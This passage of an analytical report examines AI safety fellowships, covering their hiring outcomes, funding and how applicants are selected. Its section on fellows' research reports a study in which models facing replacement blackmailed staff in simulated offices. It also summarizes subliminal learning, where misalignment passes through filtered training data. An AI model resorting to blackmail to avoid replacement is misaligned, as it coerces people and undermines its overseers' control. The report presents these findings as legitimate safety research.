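Fellows also seem to far outnumber new research jobs. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. Kidd cited an estimate that the field grows by about 25 percent a year. If there were 500 technical safety researchers in 2024, as MATS estimated, that growth would add only about 160 in 2026. For 80 percent of the year's fellows to work in the field, at least 1,600 would need jobs. These estimates are rough and exclude policy jobs and vacancies created when people leave. But they would have to be wrong by a factor of about ten for most fellows to find new technical research jobs.

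MATS's extensions and its new Residency let researchers gain experience without applying for a new place every few months. The Residency is still a temporary post, lasting 6 to 24 months according to MATS.

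## AI companies' own fellowships and their hiring from them, 2024 to 2026

Some organizations hire fellows from the fellowships they run. Anthropic announced a fellowship in December 2024 and has since hired more than a third of its past fellows. OpenAI started one in 2026. Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) get to know possible recruits by supplying mentors to independent programs such as MATS.

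### The Anthropic Fellows Program

In its launch announcement, Anthropic described a pilot in which 10 to 15 fellows would do full-time safety research for six months with mentors from the company. The pilot was mainly for mid-career technical professionals who wanted to move into AI safety, but anyone could apply. Anthropic would support the fellows without employing them, and wanted each to finish as first or joint first author of a paper. It had some reason to expect this to work, because in the previous year its researchers had completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators, many of which had appeared at leading conferences.

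The program grew quickly, and according to Anthropic, more than 200 people had taken part by late 2026, in fellowships lasting four months each. The stipend is $3,850 a week. *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026) puts the total at a little over $65,000 per fellow. The stipend is more than three times the $5,000 a month that MATS offered its autumn 2026 fellows, though MATS also covers housing. With the full computing budget of about $15,000 a month, a fellow costs Anthropic about $125,000, excluding mentors and offices.

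Applicants must be fluent in Python and have the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada, but they don't need a doctorate, publications or experience in machine learning. Anthropic sponsors visas for employees but not for fellows, so it could hire some people who are ineligible for the fellowship. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) recommends the program to new graduates, a younger group than Anthropic first had in mind, although a university careers office would naturally address its own students.

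Mentors pitch project ideas to the fellows, who choose one and then shape it with the mentor. Anthropic's stream at MATS works in much the same way. Every option is a question that someone at Anthropic already wants answered. Fellows mostly use open-source models and public interfaces instead of the company's internal systems, which makes the work easier to publish and easier for other researchers to repeat. As a result, a mentor sees how well a fellow runs experiments but learns little about how they would cope with Anthropic's own code.

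### Papers and jobs

Anthropic has advertised three sets of results for its fellows:

| When | Research | Jobs at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Over 80% "produced papers" | Over 40% received a full-time offer |
| April to June 2026 | Over 80% in "one of our earlier cohorts" produced papers | 25 to 50% received a full-time offer |
| Late 2026 | Over 65% have published work | Over 35% joined to work full-time on AI safety |

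Both rates seem to have fallen, but the figures don't measure the same things. In January, Anthropic applied the 80 percent figure to its "previous cohorts". By April it applied the figure to a single cohort, which Rumage identifies as the first. If that cohort had 10 to 15 people, as planned, one paper author more or fewer would change the result by 7 to 10 percentage points.

The late 2026 figure covers everyone since early 2025, probably including people who had only just finished or were still in the program. Suppose 160 of 200 fellows had finished, and 130 of those 160 had published but none of the other 40 had. The share who had published would be 65 percent of all fellows but 81 percent of those who had finished. Counting people too early could therefore explain the entire fall. The shorter program, a weaker group of fellows, or projects that produce software instead of papers could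 also explain it.

The figures on jobs are even harder to compare, because the earlier ones are for offers and the latest is for people who joined. If 40 percent of fellows received an offer and one in eight of those declined, 35 percent would join. The range of 25 to 50 percent suggests that the offer rate differed a lot between cohorts, so a small change in the average is weak evidence of a trend.

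The number of people hired has grown. Thirty-five percent of 160 past fellows would be 56 people, while 40 percent of the first cohort would be about four to six. Anthropic doesn't promise anyone a job, but it says suitable applicants "would be interested in a full-time role" there. Hiring was therefore one of the program's purposes, and Anthropic's rate is high partly because it invited applications from people interested in working there.

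### From a fellow's project to a company's research

Companies often train one model on text that another has written, after filtering out anything undesirable. *Subliminal Learning* (2025), a study led by two Anthropic fellows, Alex Cloud and Minh Le, found a weakness in this method. Cloud, Le and their colleagues instructed a language model to love owls and then had it continue sequences of numbers. They kept only the answers that consisted entirely of numbers and trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. The copy still became much more likely to prefer owls.

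The researchers got a similar result with a more worrying trait, misalignment. They had a misaligned model write out its reasoning on mathematics problems and kept only the reasoning that was correct and looked harmless. A model trained on this text still gave some misaligned answers to unrelated questions.

The effect generally did not occur when the two models had different origins. For example, numbers from GPT-4.1 nano passed a preference to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano, but not to Qwen2.5, a model from a different company. The numbers therefore seem to contain patterns specific to one model rather than a hidden meaning that any model could pick up. The team also proved that if both models start with the same parameters, training the second on any of the first's output for one sufficiently small step moves it towards the first.

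*Nature* published a version of the study in April 2026. Nature Asia (2026) reports that the mechanism is still unclear and that traits such as a favorite animal are much simpler than those that matter for safety. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) disputes how general the effect is and attributes it to LoRA, which adjusts a model by training a small number of added parameters. But Cloud and colleagues found the effect in a simple network that recognizes handwritten digits, which suggests that it doesn't depend on LoRA alone.

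The fellows' mentors included Samuel Marks of Anthropic and Owain Evans of the research group Truthful AI, and their coauthors included a researcher at the Alignment Research Center. According to the acknowledgements of the *Nature* version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the Fellows Program made the work possible and an Open Philanthropy grant to Truthful AI supported some of it.

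Anthropic gained a result about a method that AI companies use, and Alex Cloud later joined its alignment science staff. MATS's *Alex Cloud* now lists him as a mentor. He was the kind of experienced newcomer the program originally wanted, with a doctorate in statistics and earlier work on reinforcement learning at Amazon and a games company.

Another project affected how Anthropic trains Claude. Fellows put 16 models from various companies into simulated offices, where the models could send emails and read sensitive information. When they faced replacement or a conflict with their goals, some models blackmailed staff. Anthropic later used these scenarios to test its own models. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96 percent of cases, while no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so.

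In one Anthropic experiment, training on examples of good behavior that closely resembled the test reduced the rate of misaligned behavior only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also included reasoning about values and ethics, the rate fell to 3 percent. Anthropic warns that training on prompts very close to a test may not improve behavior elsewhere. Still, a few months of work by fellows gave its staff a clear failure to study and a way to measure progress on it.

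### Tracks for more capable models

In spring 2026 Anthropic extended the program beyond safety and security, adding tracks in reinforcement learning, in machine learning systems and performance, and in economics and the effects of AI on society. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for doing a task well. According to Anthropic, fellows on that track might build tasks that make Claude better at skills in their own fields, build tasks related to safety, or improve training data. For the systems track, Anthropic suggests projects such as simulating the workloads of specialized AI chips and adapting open-source software to run on more kinds of chip.

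The whole program's description changed at the same time. In January its purpose was to "accelerate AI safety research and foster research talent", and by April it was to "foster AI research and engineering talent". The January advertisement was aimed at people who wanted to reduce catastrophic risks and move into safety research, while the newer tracks are aimed at people who want AI to be safe and beneficial and hope to move into AI research.

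Anthropic calls some of the new projects "capabilities-focused". Better training software can help safety researchers, but it helps everyone else at the company just as much. The program began as a way to bring people into safety research and has become, in part, a general recruiting program for Anthropic. A count of new safety researchers should exclude the fellows whose job was to make Claude more capable, but Anthropic doesn't say how many there have been. Its late 2026 announcement mentions only safety topics, so the 200 fellows may not include people on the other tracks.

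Anthropic keeps safety and capabilities work partly separate. Constellation, the Berkeley research center, handles applications and supports the safety and security fellows, while Anthropic directly supports those on capabilities projects. In June 2026, all applicants still used the same portal. They could say which track they preferred, but Anthropic considered them for every track by default. It was planning to separate the applications.

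### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK government

OpenAI (2026) announced its Safety Fellowship in April 2026. The first cohort runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027, so it has no final results yet. The terms resemble Anthropic's, with mentors from the company, a stipend, money for computing, and desks at Constellation for those who want them. OpenAI expects each fellow to produce something substantial, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. It invites applicants from social science and privacy research as well as computer science. Fellows can use OpenAI's models through the public interface but have no access to internal systems.

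The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) points out that OpenAI announced the program hours after *The New Yorker* reported that the company had dissolved two of its safety teams. A third, the Mission Alignment team, had closed that February. The timing is weak evidence about OpenAI's motives, since a company can hardly arrange a five-month program in a few hours. The Next Web is more persuasive in doubting that outsiders can replace a company's own safety researchers. People with no access to internal systems can't check how OpenAI trains and monitors its unreleased models.

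Google DeepMind does not appear to have a comparable safety fellowship, but its safety researchers supervise fellows in London through MATS. MATS's *Google DeepMind* lists possible projects such as training a model that has a secret, and testing which kinds of reinforcement learning make a model's written reasoning harder to follow. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announces up to $10 million, with several partners, for outside research on the safety of large numbers of interacting AI systems.

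DeepMind pays for academic fellowships in other sciences, including one in genomics at the Wellcome Sanger Institute, where the fellow can choose any research direction. A safety fellow who picks from a company's list of proposed projects has much less freedom but gets more help from the company's researchers.

For technical posts, UK AISI's *Careers* describes a written application, one or two skills assessments, and two to four interviews, but doesn't mention a fellowship. But AISI researchers lead at least two streams at MATS. One of them, MATS's *UK AISI Alignment Red Team*, looks for signs that models might behave in ways that lead to a loss of control.

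UK AISI helps fund grants for established researchers through the Alignment Project. According to UK AISI, the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, an average of roughly £450,000 each. Grants of that size can support a small team, which a newcomer is unlikely to have.

### How employers recruit through independent programs

A company researcher who mentors at an independent program works with a fellow for months and can then recommend the fellow to colleagues or act as a reference for another employer. If the mentor's own team has a vacancy, it can make a return offer, a permanent job for someone who has already worked with the team temporarily. The program finds the fellow and pays the stipend, and the employer learns far more about the fellow than it could from an interview.

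AISI's staff include people who took this route. Asa Cooper Stickland, a researcher there, was a fellow under Evans at MATS and has since mentored for MATS, SPAR and Pivotal. MATS's *UKAISI Red-Team* also lists Giorgi Giglemiani, who did research at LASR Labs before joining AISI. Pivotal says its alumni work at AISI and Google DeepMind, among other places. Former fellows are useful mentors because they know what a short project can show about a person, but they may also prefer applicants who resemble themselves.

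MATS has tried to find out what these employers want. In early 2024 its staff interviewed 31 people, including senior researchers, leaders of organizations and funders, for between 30 minutes and two hours each. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, the MATS report on these interviews, sorts researchers into three types:

- Connectors develop new ideas that link theory with experiments.
- Iterators run experiments quickly and use each result to decide what to try next.
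- Amplifiers know enough about the research to be useful, but are best at managing people and projects.

Safety teams at the large companies most wanted experienced iterators with a strong background in machine learning, because they had more experiments than people to run them. They also wanted excellent programmers who could navigate a huge company codebase. Small organizations wanted iterators too, but few wanted connectors, since most had formed around one founder's ideas. Organizations with 10 to 30 staff had the greatest need for amplifiers.

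MATS decided to admit more iterators, who were easier to identify, train and place in jobs. It also decided not to select against amplifiers, and to give connectors room to develop, which it expected to take longer. So employers' needs influenced whom an independent program admitted, including people who would never work for those employers.

The answers to such a survey depend on whom MATS asked. One reader compared asking existing organizations how many connectors they need to asking a company how many CEOs it wants. The comparison is apt because someone with an original research agenda may be most useful as the founder of a new organization. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team also objected that the team's most important vacancy was for a manager, and that its recent work would have been impossible without research engineers. A MATS staff member replied that one manager makes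 room for an estimated 5 to 10 more iterators, so a program should still produce more iterators than managers.

Newer evidence suggests demand is changing. MATS's interviews in late 2025 found a continuing preference for iterators, but most of the technical organizations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine work in experiments. Employers also expected to need fewer junior people for technical tasks within two to five years. Senior engineers can recognize bad AI-written code that junior engineers often accept. Around the same time, Ryan Kidd told Into AI Safety that amplifiers were the easiest opportunity for programs that bring people into the field.

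These are predictions, and MATS has not formally checked how accurate the 2024 ones were. But a fellowship that mainly trains people to run experiments quickly could be preparing them for work that AI will soon do. Judgment about which experiments are worth running should stay useful for longer.

According to the 2025 interviews, companies separate safety research from building safeguards into products, and they fill most of the product jobs with engineers they already employ. Fellows have a better chance at the research jobs, especially if they have a specialty such as testing language models, but some large organizations that could supervise more researchers could not get permission to add staff.

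### Should donors pay for this?

Nearly all of MATS's money comes from philanthropy, and MATS advertises mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. When one of these companies hires a fellow, donors have in effect paid for a long job trial. Donors also funded MATS's research into whom the companies want to hire, according to the acknowledgements in both of its interview reports.

AI companies compete with independent organizations for the same fellows. Those organizations are short of senior researchers, and a fellow who joins a company is less likely to become one of theirs. This matters most for work that requires independence from the companies, such as checking their claims about their own models.

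Commenters on *Talent needs in technical AI safety*, the LessWrong version of the 2024 report, disagreed about whether people concerned about safety should work at OpenAI. One argued that the fewer such people want to work there, the stronger the case for each of them to join. Another replied that those who join in junior positions have almost no power to change the company, could do useful work elsewhere, and make it easier for OpenAI to look responsible. The case for joining depends on a junior researcher being able to make some difference there, and neither side offered evidence about that.

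Fellows are more likely to do research than to build product safeguards, and outsiders can do much of that research with open models and public interfaces, as Anthropic's own fellows do. This weakens the best argument for sending people to the companies, which is that some safety work can happen only there. For example, a product safeguard has to prevent harmful answers without making the model worse at coding or following instructions, and outsiders can't practice this on a company's own systems. But companies mostly fill these jobs with their existing engineers.

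The companies also contribute, which is a better reply to the complaint about money. Their employees spend many hours supervising fellows at independent programs, often on company time. Anthropic also pays for its own fellows. At current rates, 200 fellowships would cost about $25 million, compared with the $20.9 million in cash donations that MATS received in 2025. Anthropic says that many of its fellows have gone on to safety work at other organizations, so those organizations benefit from its program too.

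OpenAI also supports AISI's Alignment Project. It argues in the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* that the hardest problems need independent teams that test different assumptions. This is a good reason to fund independent research and to worry about who hires the researchers.

Independent organizations probably lose less talent to AI companies than it first appears. In winter 2023–24, about a fifth of MATS fellows expected that without the program they would have worked at a technology company on something other than AI safety, so independent organizations would not have had them anyway. Chris Clay's LinkedIn data also suggest that most alumni who stay in the field work at nonprofits. But those figures count everyone equally, and independent organizations would lose much more if the companies hired the few fellows who could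 have led new research.

The complaint about money is stronger and also easier to address. Companies could fund the fellows their employees supervise at donor-funded programs, which would leave more donations for fellows whose mentors work elsewhere.

Payment would not reduce the companies' influence over what fellows study, and might increase it. Company mentors allow results that embarrass their employers. The blackmail study made one of Anthropic's models look bad, and the subliminal learning study exposed a weakness in a common training method. But mentors are less likely to propose projects on whether their company should slow down, or on how a government could force it to, so fellows who want to study those questions need mentors who work elsewhere.

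## How applicants are selected, 2022 to 2026

Mentors choose both their fellows and the questions they offer, but most applications to MATS no longer reach a mentor. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026. A language model scored their applications, about 800 applications went to mentors, and 126 applicants received offers.

### From mentors' questions to central review

In 2023 MATS mentors still chose their own fellows, as they had in 2022, according to *SERI MATS Summer 2023 Cohort*.

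*My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes one person's application for summer 2024, when there were 40 mentors. After a short general form, the applicant wrote answers, some several hundred words long, for 13 mentors. Only three of those 13 offered an interview, but nine mentors outside that group also did. Nine of the twelve interviews took place in one week. Five mentors wanted to accept the applicant, who then turned MATS down.

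Mentors had full control under this system, but several could review the same applicant, and applicants wrote long answers before anyone had checked whether they had a realistic chance. According to MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, streams still reviewed their own applicants in summer 2025, but MATS added a partial central review for the early 2026 cohort and made review fully central for summer 2026.

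### Applications and acceptance rates

| MATS cohort | Who reviewed applications | Completed applications | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | Each mentor | About 95 | 33% |
| Summer 2024 | Each stream | 1,184 | – |
| Winter 2024–25 | Each stream | 878 | 9% |
| Summer 2025 | Each stream | 1,454 | 7% |
| Early 2026 | Each stream, after some central review | 1,296 | About 8% |
| Summer 2026 | Central review, then streams | 2,210 | 6% |

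The application numbers from 2024 onwards come from MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*. The 2022 number is an estimate based on the acceptance rate and the 31 fellows. The early 2026 rate is what one applicant heard, and the summer 2026 rate counts offers, which some people may have declined.

The table makes the latest increase look larger than it probably was. The 4.3 percent acceptance rate that Ryan Kidd cited for summer 2025 is a share of everyone who submitted the first form. In the comment thread *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, Kidd adds that MATS accepted about 7 percent of those who completed every stage. If 98 fellows were 4.3 percent, almost 2,300 people submitted the first form. The 2026 total also seems to count everyone who did so, which means MATS may have had about as many applicants in summer 2025 as in summer 2026. MATS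 is much more selective than it was in 2022, but it may not have become more selective since 2025.

Acceptance rates at other programs vary widely. Pivotal's organizers estimate theirs at 3.5 percent in *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025), an applicant to seven programs recalls rates of about 1 percent at ERA and 18 percent at SPAR. These are one person's recollections, but SPAR publishes similar figures for fall 2025. It accepted 13 percent of people who applied to one or two projects, 20 percent of those who applied to three to five, and 33 percent of those who applied to six to ten.

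Someone who applies to several programs can have a much better chance of getting into at least one than any of these rates suggests.

### The summer 2026 process at MATS

In a January 2026 post, MATS described a general application that takes one to two hours, followed by reference checks, tests and interviews that depend on the stream.

The details come from a separate website with 31 analyses of MATS admissions, including MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* (10.0 is the summer 2026 cohort). The site, dated 10 May 2026, lists no author but uses application records and mentors' evaluations that only MATS would normally have. It mentions a CLAUDE.md file, which typically holds instructions for Anthropic's coding agent, so AI probably did some of the work. The tables are more reliable than the summaries, which sometimes contradict them.

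According to MATS, the process had three stages:

1. Applicants described their background and motivation and chose one or more tracks. A language model rejected those who clearly fell below a minimum standard. Of 2,203 applicants, 1,991 passed.
2. A language model scored the remaining applications against written criteria. MATS meant to send about the top 600 to mentors, but with various exceptions 804 people got through.
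3. Applicants chose streams, and the streams reviewed them. At least one stream tested, interviewed or otherwise followed up with 519 people. Streams put 189 people on their ranked lists. MATS made offers to 126 of these and put the other 63 on a waiting list.

The exceptions included 14 people with very good coding test scores. Streams ranked five of them, but none of the 14 lowest scorers who had got through in the normal way. The numbers are tiny, but they suggest that it can be worth giving applicants a second way to get through besides a single score.

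The language model also generated recommendations on which streams suited each applicant. These were useful for ruling people out, since streams almost never ranked an applicant they had been advised to reject. They were nearly useless for choosing among the rest, since streams ranked only about 3 percent of the recommended applicants.

Other programs with too many applications have tried similar tools. Staff at Purdue University used OpenAI's models to help assess about 1,200 statements from applicants to an undergraduate summer research program (Aggarwal, Kobak and Howarter, 2026).

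### How the score worked

On the empirical track, which covers experimental research and attracted three quarters of applicants, the formula was:

score = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

technical execution = 0.50 × machine learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

Relevance was 1 if the applicant's research experience closely matched the streams they wanted, 0.85 if it was in a neighboring area and 0.60 if it was distant. MATS's *Does the policy/governance rubric work?* explains that the criteria for the policy tracks replaced technical execution with analytical communication.

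A hypothetical applicant finishing a doctorate in physics might score 3 for research skills in a neighboring area, 2 for machine learning engineering, 3 for software engineering, 4 for mathematics and 3 for soft skills. This example assumes that each part is scored from 0 to 4, as the final score is.

- Research: 0.50 × 3 × 0.85 = 1.275
- Technical execution: 0.50 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.20 × 4 = 2.7, and 0.35 × 2.7 = 0.945
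- Soft skills: 0.15 × 3 = 0.45
- Total: 2.67

Her score is above the average for empirical applicants who reached mentors, which was a little under 2.5. The formula favored people who had already done similar research. She would have scored 2.90 if the language model had rated her research a close match, and 2.30, below the average, if it had rated her research distant. That difference of 0.60 is larger than the 0.35 she would have gained by raising her machine learning engineering from 2 to the maximum of 4.

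MATS chose the weights by judgment. MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* uses a statistical model to find the weights that best predict streams' choices. In the model, research skills rise to 57 percent of the total and mathematics rises from 7 to 23 percent, while machine learning engineering falls from 17.5 percent to zero. Engineering may still matter, because its zero weight may reflect overlap with the other skills. The new weights predicted choices only slightly better, and even that gain may be overstated, because weights usually perform best on the data used to find them.

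Interpretability streams put most weight on mathematics and research skills, while streams on controlling AI systems preferred software engineering and soft skills, so no single set of weights could suit every stream.

### Did mentors agree with the score?

The analysis uses a statistic called AUC to measure agreement. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen applicant whom a stream ranked had a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant whom no stream ranked. A score no better than chance has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1.

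MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* gives an AUC of 0.82 for all 1,683 empirical-track applicants, but the score had also helped decide which applicants mentors saw, and mentors could hardly rank people they never saw. Suppose 100 people apply, the 40 with the highest scores reach mentors, and the mentors pick eight of those 40 at random. The AUC for all 100 would be about 0.83, even though the mentors ignored the score.

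The fairer figure is 0.68, for the 791 empirical applicants who reached mentors. The score did contain some information that mentors cared about, as the results for each fifth of the applicants show:

| Applicants by score | Reached mentors | Ranked by a stream | Share of those reaching mentors who were ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 16% | 0.9% | 5% |
| Second fifth | 30% | 2.7% | 9% |
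| Middle fifth | 31% | 3.0% | 10% |
| Fourth fifth | 58% | 8.4% | 15% |
| Highest fifth | 99.7% | 28.7% | 29% |

About a quarter of the lowest three fifths of applicants by score reached mentors, although the written summary says they "essentially never" did. Mentors usually turned these applicants down too, which is the best evidence that the score worked. Even so, streams rejected about seven in ten of the top scorers.

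Many applicants also took a test of research judgment. They read about an invented AI problem, suggested explanations and decided what to investigate first. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports an AUC of 0.63 for the 393 people who took it, about the same as for the main score in that group. The two scores were almost unrelated, so using both should predict rankings better than using either alone.

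### Anthropic's take-home test

Agreement with mentors shows that the score reflected their preferences, which could be mistaken. An outside test offers another check. Anthropic and OpenAI's joint stream, described in MATS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Megastream*, looks for people who can run many experiments quickly. It gave some applicants a five-hour research engineering task that Anthropic had designed without MATS's criteria.

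MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a correlation of 0.05 between the composite score and the work-test score among the 87 people who completed the work test. A correlation of 1 would mean that both scores ranked people in exactly the same order, and 0 would mean no relationship. With so few people, the true correlation for this group could plausibly be anywhere from −0.17 to 0.26.

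This is a disappointing result, but selection makes a weak correlation likely. Everyone who took the test had already passed several filters, so their scores were close together, and small differences in a score are mostly noise. A standard formula shows how much this matters when people are selected on the score itself:

correlation in the selected group = r × u ÷ √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

Here r is the correlation among all applicants, and u is the spread of scores in the selected group divided by the spread among all applicants. If r is 0.4 and the selected group has a third of the original spread, the correlation in that group is 0.14. A test on 87 people could easily fail to detect a correlation that small.

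Applicants selected despite a low score also tend to have some other strength that the score missed, which weakens the correlation further. The take-home result therefore can't show that the score was useless for the whole pool. It does suggest that MATS shouldn't use small differences in the score to choose among strong applicants.

### Predicting how fellows will do

MATS wants to select people who will do good research during the program. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares fellows' applications with the ratings their mentors later gave them. The application measures included education, a coding test and, in the later cohorts, reviewers' scores for publications, independence and motivation.

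| Cohort | Fellows compared | Variation in ratings explained by applications | Correlation between coding test and ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 57 | 8% | −0.11 |
| Summer 2025 | 67 | 34% | −0.18 |
| Early 2026 | 55 | 26% | +0.02 |

According to the text, applications explain less than 25 percent of the variation, but the figure is higher in two of the three cohorts. The true figures may be lower than those in the table, because with seven measures and 67 people, chance alone would be expected to explain about 11 percent. But the comparison includes only people who got in, which makes applications look less informative than they are. A mentor's rating is also an imperfect measure of research ability. The safest conclusion is that applications leave most of the differences between fellows unexplained, so a good deal probably depends on the mentor, the project and what fellows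 learn after they arrive.

MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* shows that scores on the coding test predicted which applicants got in, with AUCs of 0.70 to 0.78, but not how mentors later rated those who did. The paper recommends giving the test little or no weight. That seems reasonable for choosing among good programmers, but few people with very low scores got in, so the data can't show how they would have done.

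MATS has kept a coding test but changed its content. The autumn 2026 version asked applicants to write checks on language models' output. One applicant got in with a score of 435 out of 600. Another applicant, yeedrag, was rejected despite a perfect score on the older test.

Other fields have the same problem. In *Admissions to MD-PhD programs*, Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues studied American programs that train doctors to become researchers, using data on 4,659 alumni nationally and 593 graduates of two universities. Grades, medical school entrance test scores and the other measures they examined predicted neither performance during training nor later research careers. This was true even when they compared the top and bottom fifths, so a narrow range of scores is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

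The comparison is limited because MATS considers publications and research skills, which ought to be more informative than grades, and follows fellows for months instead of decades. But the study had far more people than MATS does, and it should make any program doubt that a better formula will solve the problem. The MATS analysis similarly concludes that applications can identify people who are unlikely to succeed, but that the exact order of the top fifth is "largely guesswork".

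### The work of applying

Applicants do a lot of unpaid work for decisions this uncertain. For the 2025–26 round, yeedrag recorded the hours spent on each program:

| Program | Hours | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | 22 | Rejected after a work test |
| Astra | 17.5 | Offer, accepted |
| SPAR | 9 | Offer |
| LASR Labs | 4 | Withdrew before the final interview |
| MARS | 4 | Rejected in the second round |
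| ERA | 3.5 | Offer |
| CHAI | 3 | No decision yet |

The total is about 61 hours, counting only once the coding test that MATS and Astra share. More programs could easily reduce the burden by sharing tests and references.

An autumn 2026 fellow reports in *My MATS 11.0 application experience* that applying to MATS alone took 35 to 40 hours, more than half of them spent on 14 essay questions for nine streams. Eight of the streams rejected the applicant, as Astra and OpenAI's own fellowship already had, but the OpenAI safety team's stream at MATS accepted them.

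Central review can save applicants time if it comes before the long essays. If each summer 2026 applicant spent an hour and a half on the first form, and each of the 804 who reached mentors spent another ten hours, the total would be more than 11,000 hours, or about 90 for each offer. But people who got no further than the first form would have lost only an hour and a half. The autumn applicants had to complete their tests and essays in the same week. For winter 2027, MATS tells empirical applicants to take the tests first and write essays only if they advance. This is an improvement, although the first form is longer again and now includes a 20-minute reasoning test.

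Pivotal's organizers answer the complaint about low odds with a calculation:

expected value = chance of a place × (value of the fellowship − value of the alternative) + information gained − cost of applying

In one example, a student has a 2 percent chance of getting a fellowship worth £7,500 in money and £8,000 in contacts, learning and good done. The student would otherwise earn £3,000, so getting the fellowship is a gain of £12,500. Applying takes four hours, valued at £20 an hour, and gives the student information worth £10. The expected gain from applying is therefore 0.02 × £12,500 + £10 − £80, or £180. The £8,000 is a guess, and without it the expected gain falls to £20.

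A discouraged applicant replied that most people probably have almost no chance, while a few have a very good one. The MATS figures support this, since streams ranked about 2 percent of the lowest three fifths of applicants and 29 percent of the highest fifth. The applicant added that people might instead spend the hours applying for something easier to get, and that repeated rejection is demoralizing. The organizer answered that people can include both in the value they put on their time. The organizer also thought that standards for the last person admitted had stayed about the same, because Pivotal had grown from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025. The point about standards is fair, but the formula is of little use to an applicant who doesn't know their own chances.

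### Rejection and trying again

About 26 percent of summer 2026 applicants had applied to MATS before. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, streams ranked 15.2 percent of them and 6.2 percent of first-time applicants. Among empirical applicants who reached mentors, the figures were 25.9 and 14.6 percent. MATS plays down this second difference, but it is still large. Some returning applicants had probably improved, and others may have learned to write a better application. Those who came close the first time were probably also more likely to reapply.

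MATS encourages people to reapply and says it routinely accepts candidates after many attempts. Advice to reapply is less useful when applicants aren't told why they were rejected. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) reviews rejection letters from more than 20 organizations. Almost all of the letters suggest reapplying, and nearly half recommend BlueDot Impact, whose courses many applicants have already taken. A few offer almost no guidance.

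Some organizations write better rejection letters. ML4Good, which runs training camps, has seven versions for different kinds of applicant. MATS varies its letters by stage, and one person who reached the third stage received long comments on a work test, written in large part by a language model. The person who wrote Constellation's letter asked readers of the review how to improve it. Another commenter noted that detailed feedback takes staff time and can create legal risks, and suggested giving more of it to people who get further. That seems right, since those people have done the most work and are the most likely to succeed next time.

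### AI-written answers

MATS also has to decide how to treat applicants who use AI. It ran their answers through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that 37 percent of applicants had at least one answer flagged as very likely AI-written. Pangram flagged about half of the answers to technical governance questions.

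Applicants wrote an essay on how their work would reduce AI risk. Streams ranked 5.1 percent of those whose essay Pangram flagged for AI writing, compared with 9.7 percent of those whose essay it classified as human-written. Reviewers may have marked the flagged essays down, or the essays may have been worse. Pangram can also be wrong, especially about people who write in a second language and use AI to correct their English. MATS credited Claude with suggestions on wording in its post inviting applications for that summer.

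Cheating on tests is a clearer problem. MATS found that 24 of the 393 people who took the research judgment test had misused AI. Their average score was as high as the best honest group's, but streams ranked only three of them. Anyone who cheated undetected would have looked like an excellent candidate. The analysis recommends a clearer policy on AI use, which would at least be fairer to people who avoid it now because they are unsure of the rules.

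### Able people who miss out

The 63 people on the summer 2026 waiting list are the easiest to identify. At least one stream wanted each of them, but MATS initially had no place for them. The review of rejection letters suggests that programs could refer such applicants to one another, though its author doubts that organizations would trust each other's judgment enough.

The score eliminated 1,187 applicants after the first stage, before mentors could consider them. Nobody knows how many of them were good candidates. Mentors ranked 5 percent of the low scorers who did advance, and at that rate streams would have wanted about 59 of the eliminated applicants. The real number is probably smaller, because some of the low scorers who advanced were let through for a particular strength.

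MATS says it welcomes talented people overlooked by traditional routes. But its formula rewards closely related research, and MATS found that, among types of reference, one from an AI safety organization was most strongly associated with selection. Both are reasonable evidence of ability, but they are hard to get without already having a way into the field. One atypical applicant, who had no doctorate or coding skills, had great difficulty finding a mentor who wanted someone to spend time just thinking about intelligence, and was unsure about applying at all.

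MATS could estimate how many good applicants it is missing by sending mentors a small random sample of the applications it would normally reject, without showing the scores. Mentors would have to read perhaps 50 more applications in total. If they wanted almost none of the applicants, MATS could be more confident in the score, and if they wanted several, it would have found some of the people it has been turning away.

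## Do fellowships train researchers or screen them for employers?

MATS fellows' applications explain less than half of the differences in their later ratings. Some fellows may learn more than others during the program, or mentors may notice abilities that didn't show in the applications. An employer gets a capable researcher either way, but the distinction matters to donors because training increases the number of people who can do the research, while screening helps employers find those who already can.

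### The case for each account

The economist Gary Becker developed the theory of human capital in the 1960s. In this theory, education is an investment that takes time and money now and makes a person more productive later, and employers pay trained people more because they do better work.

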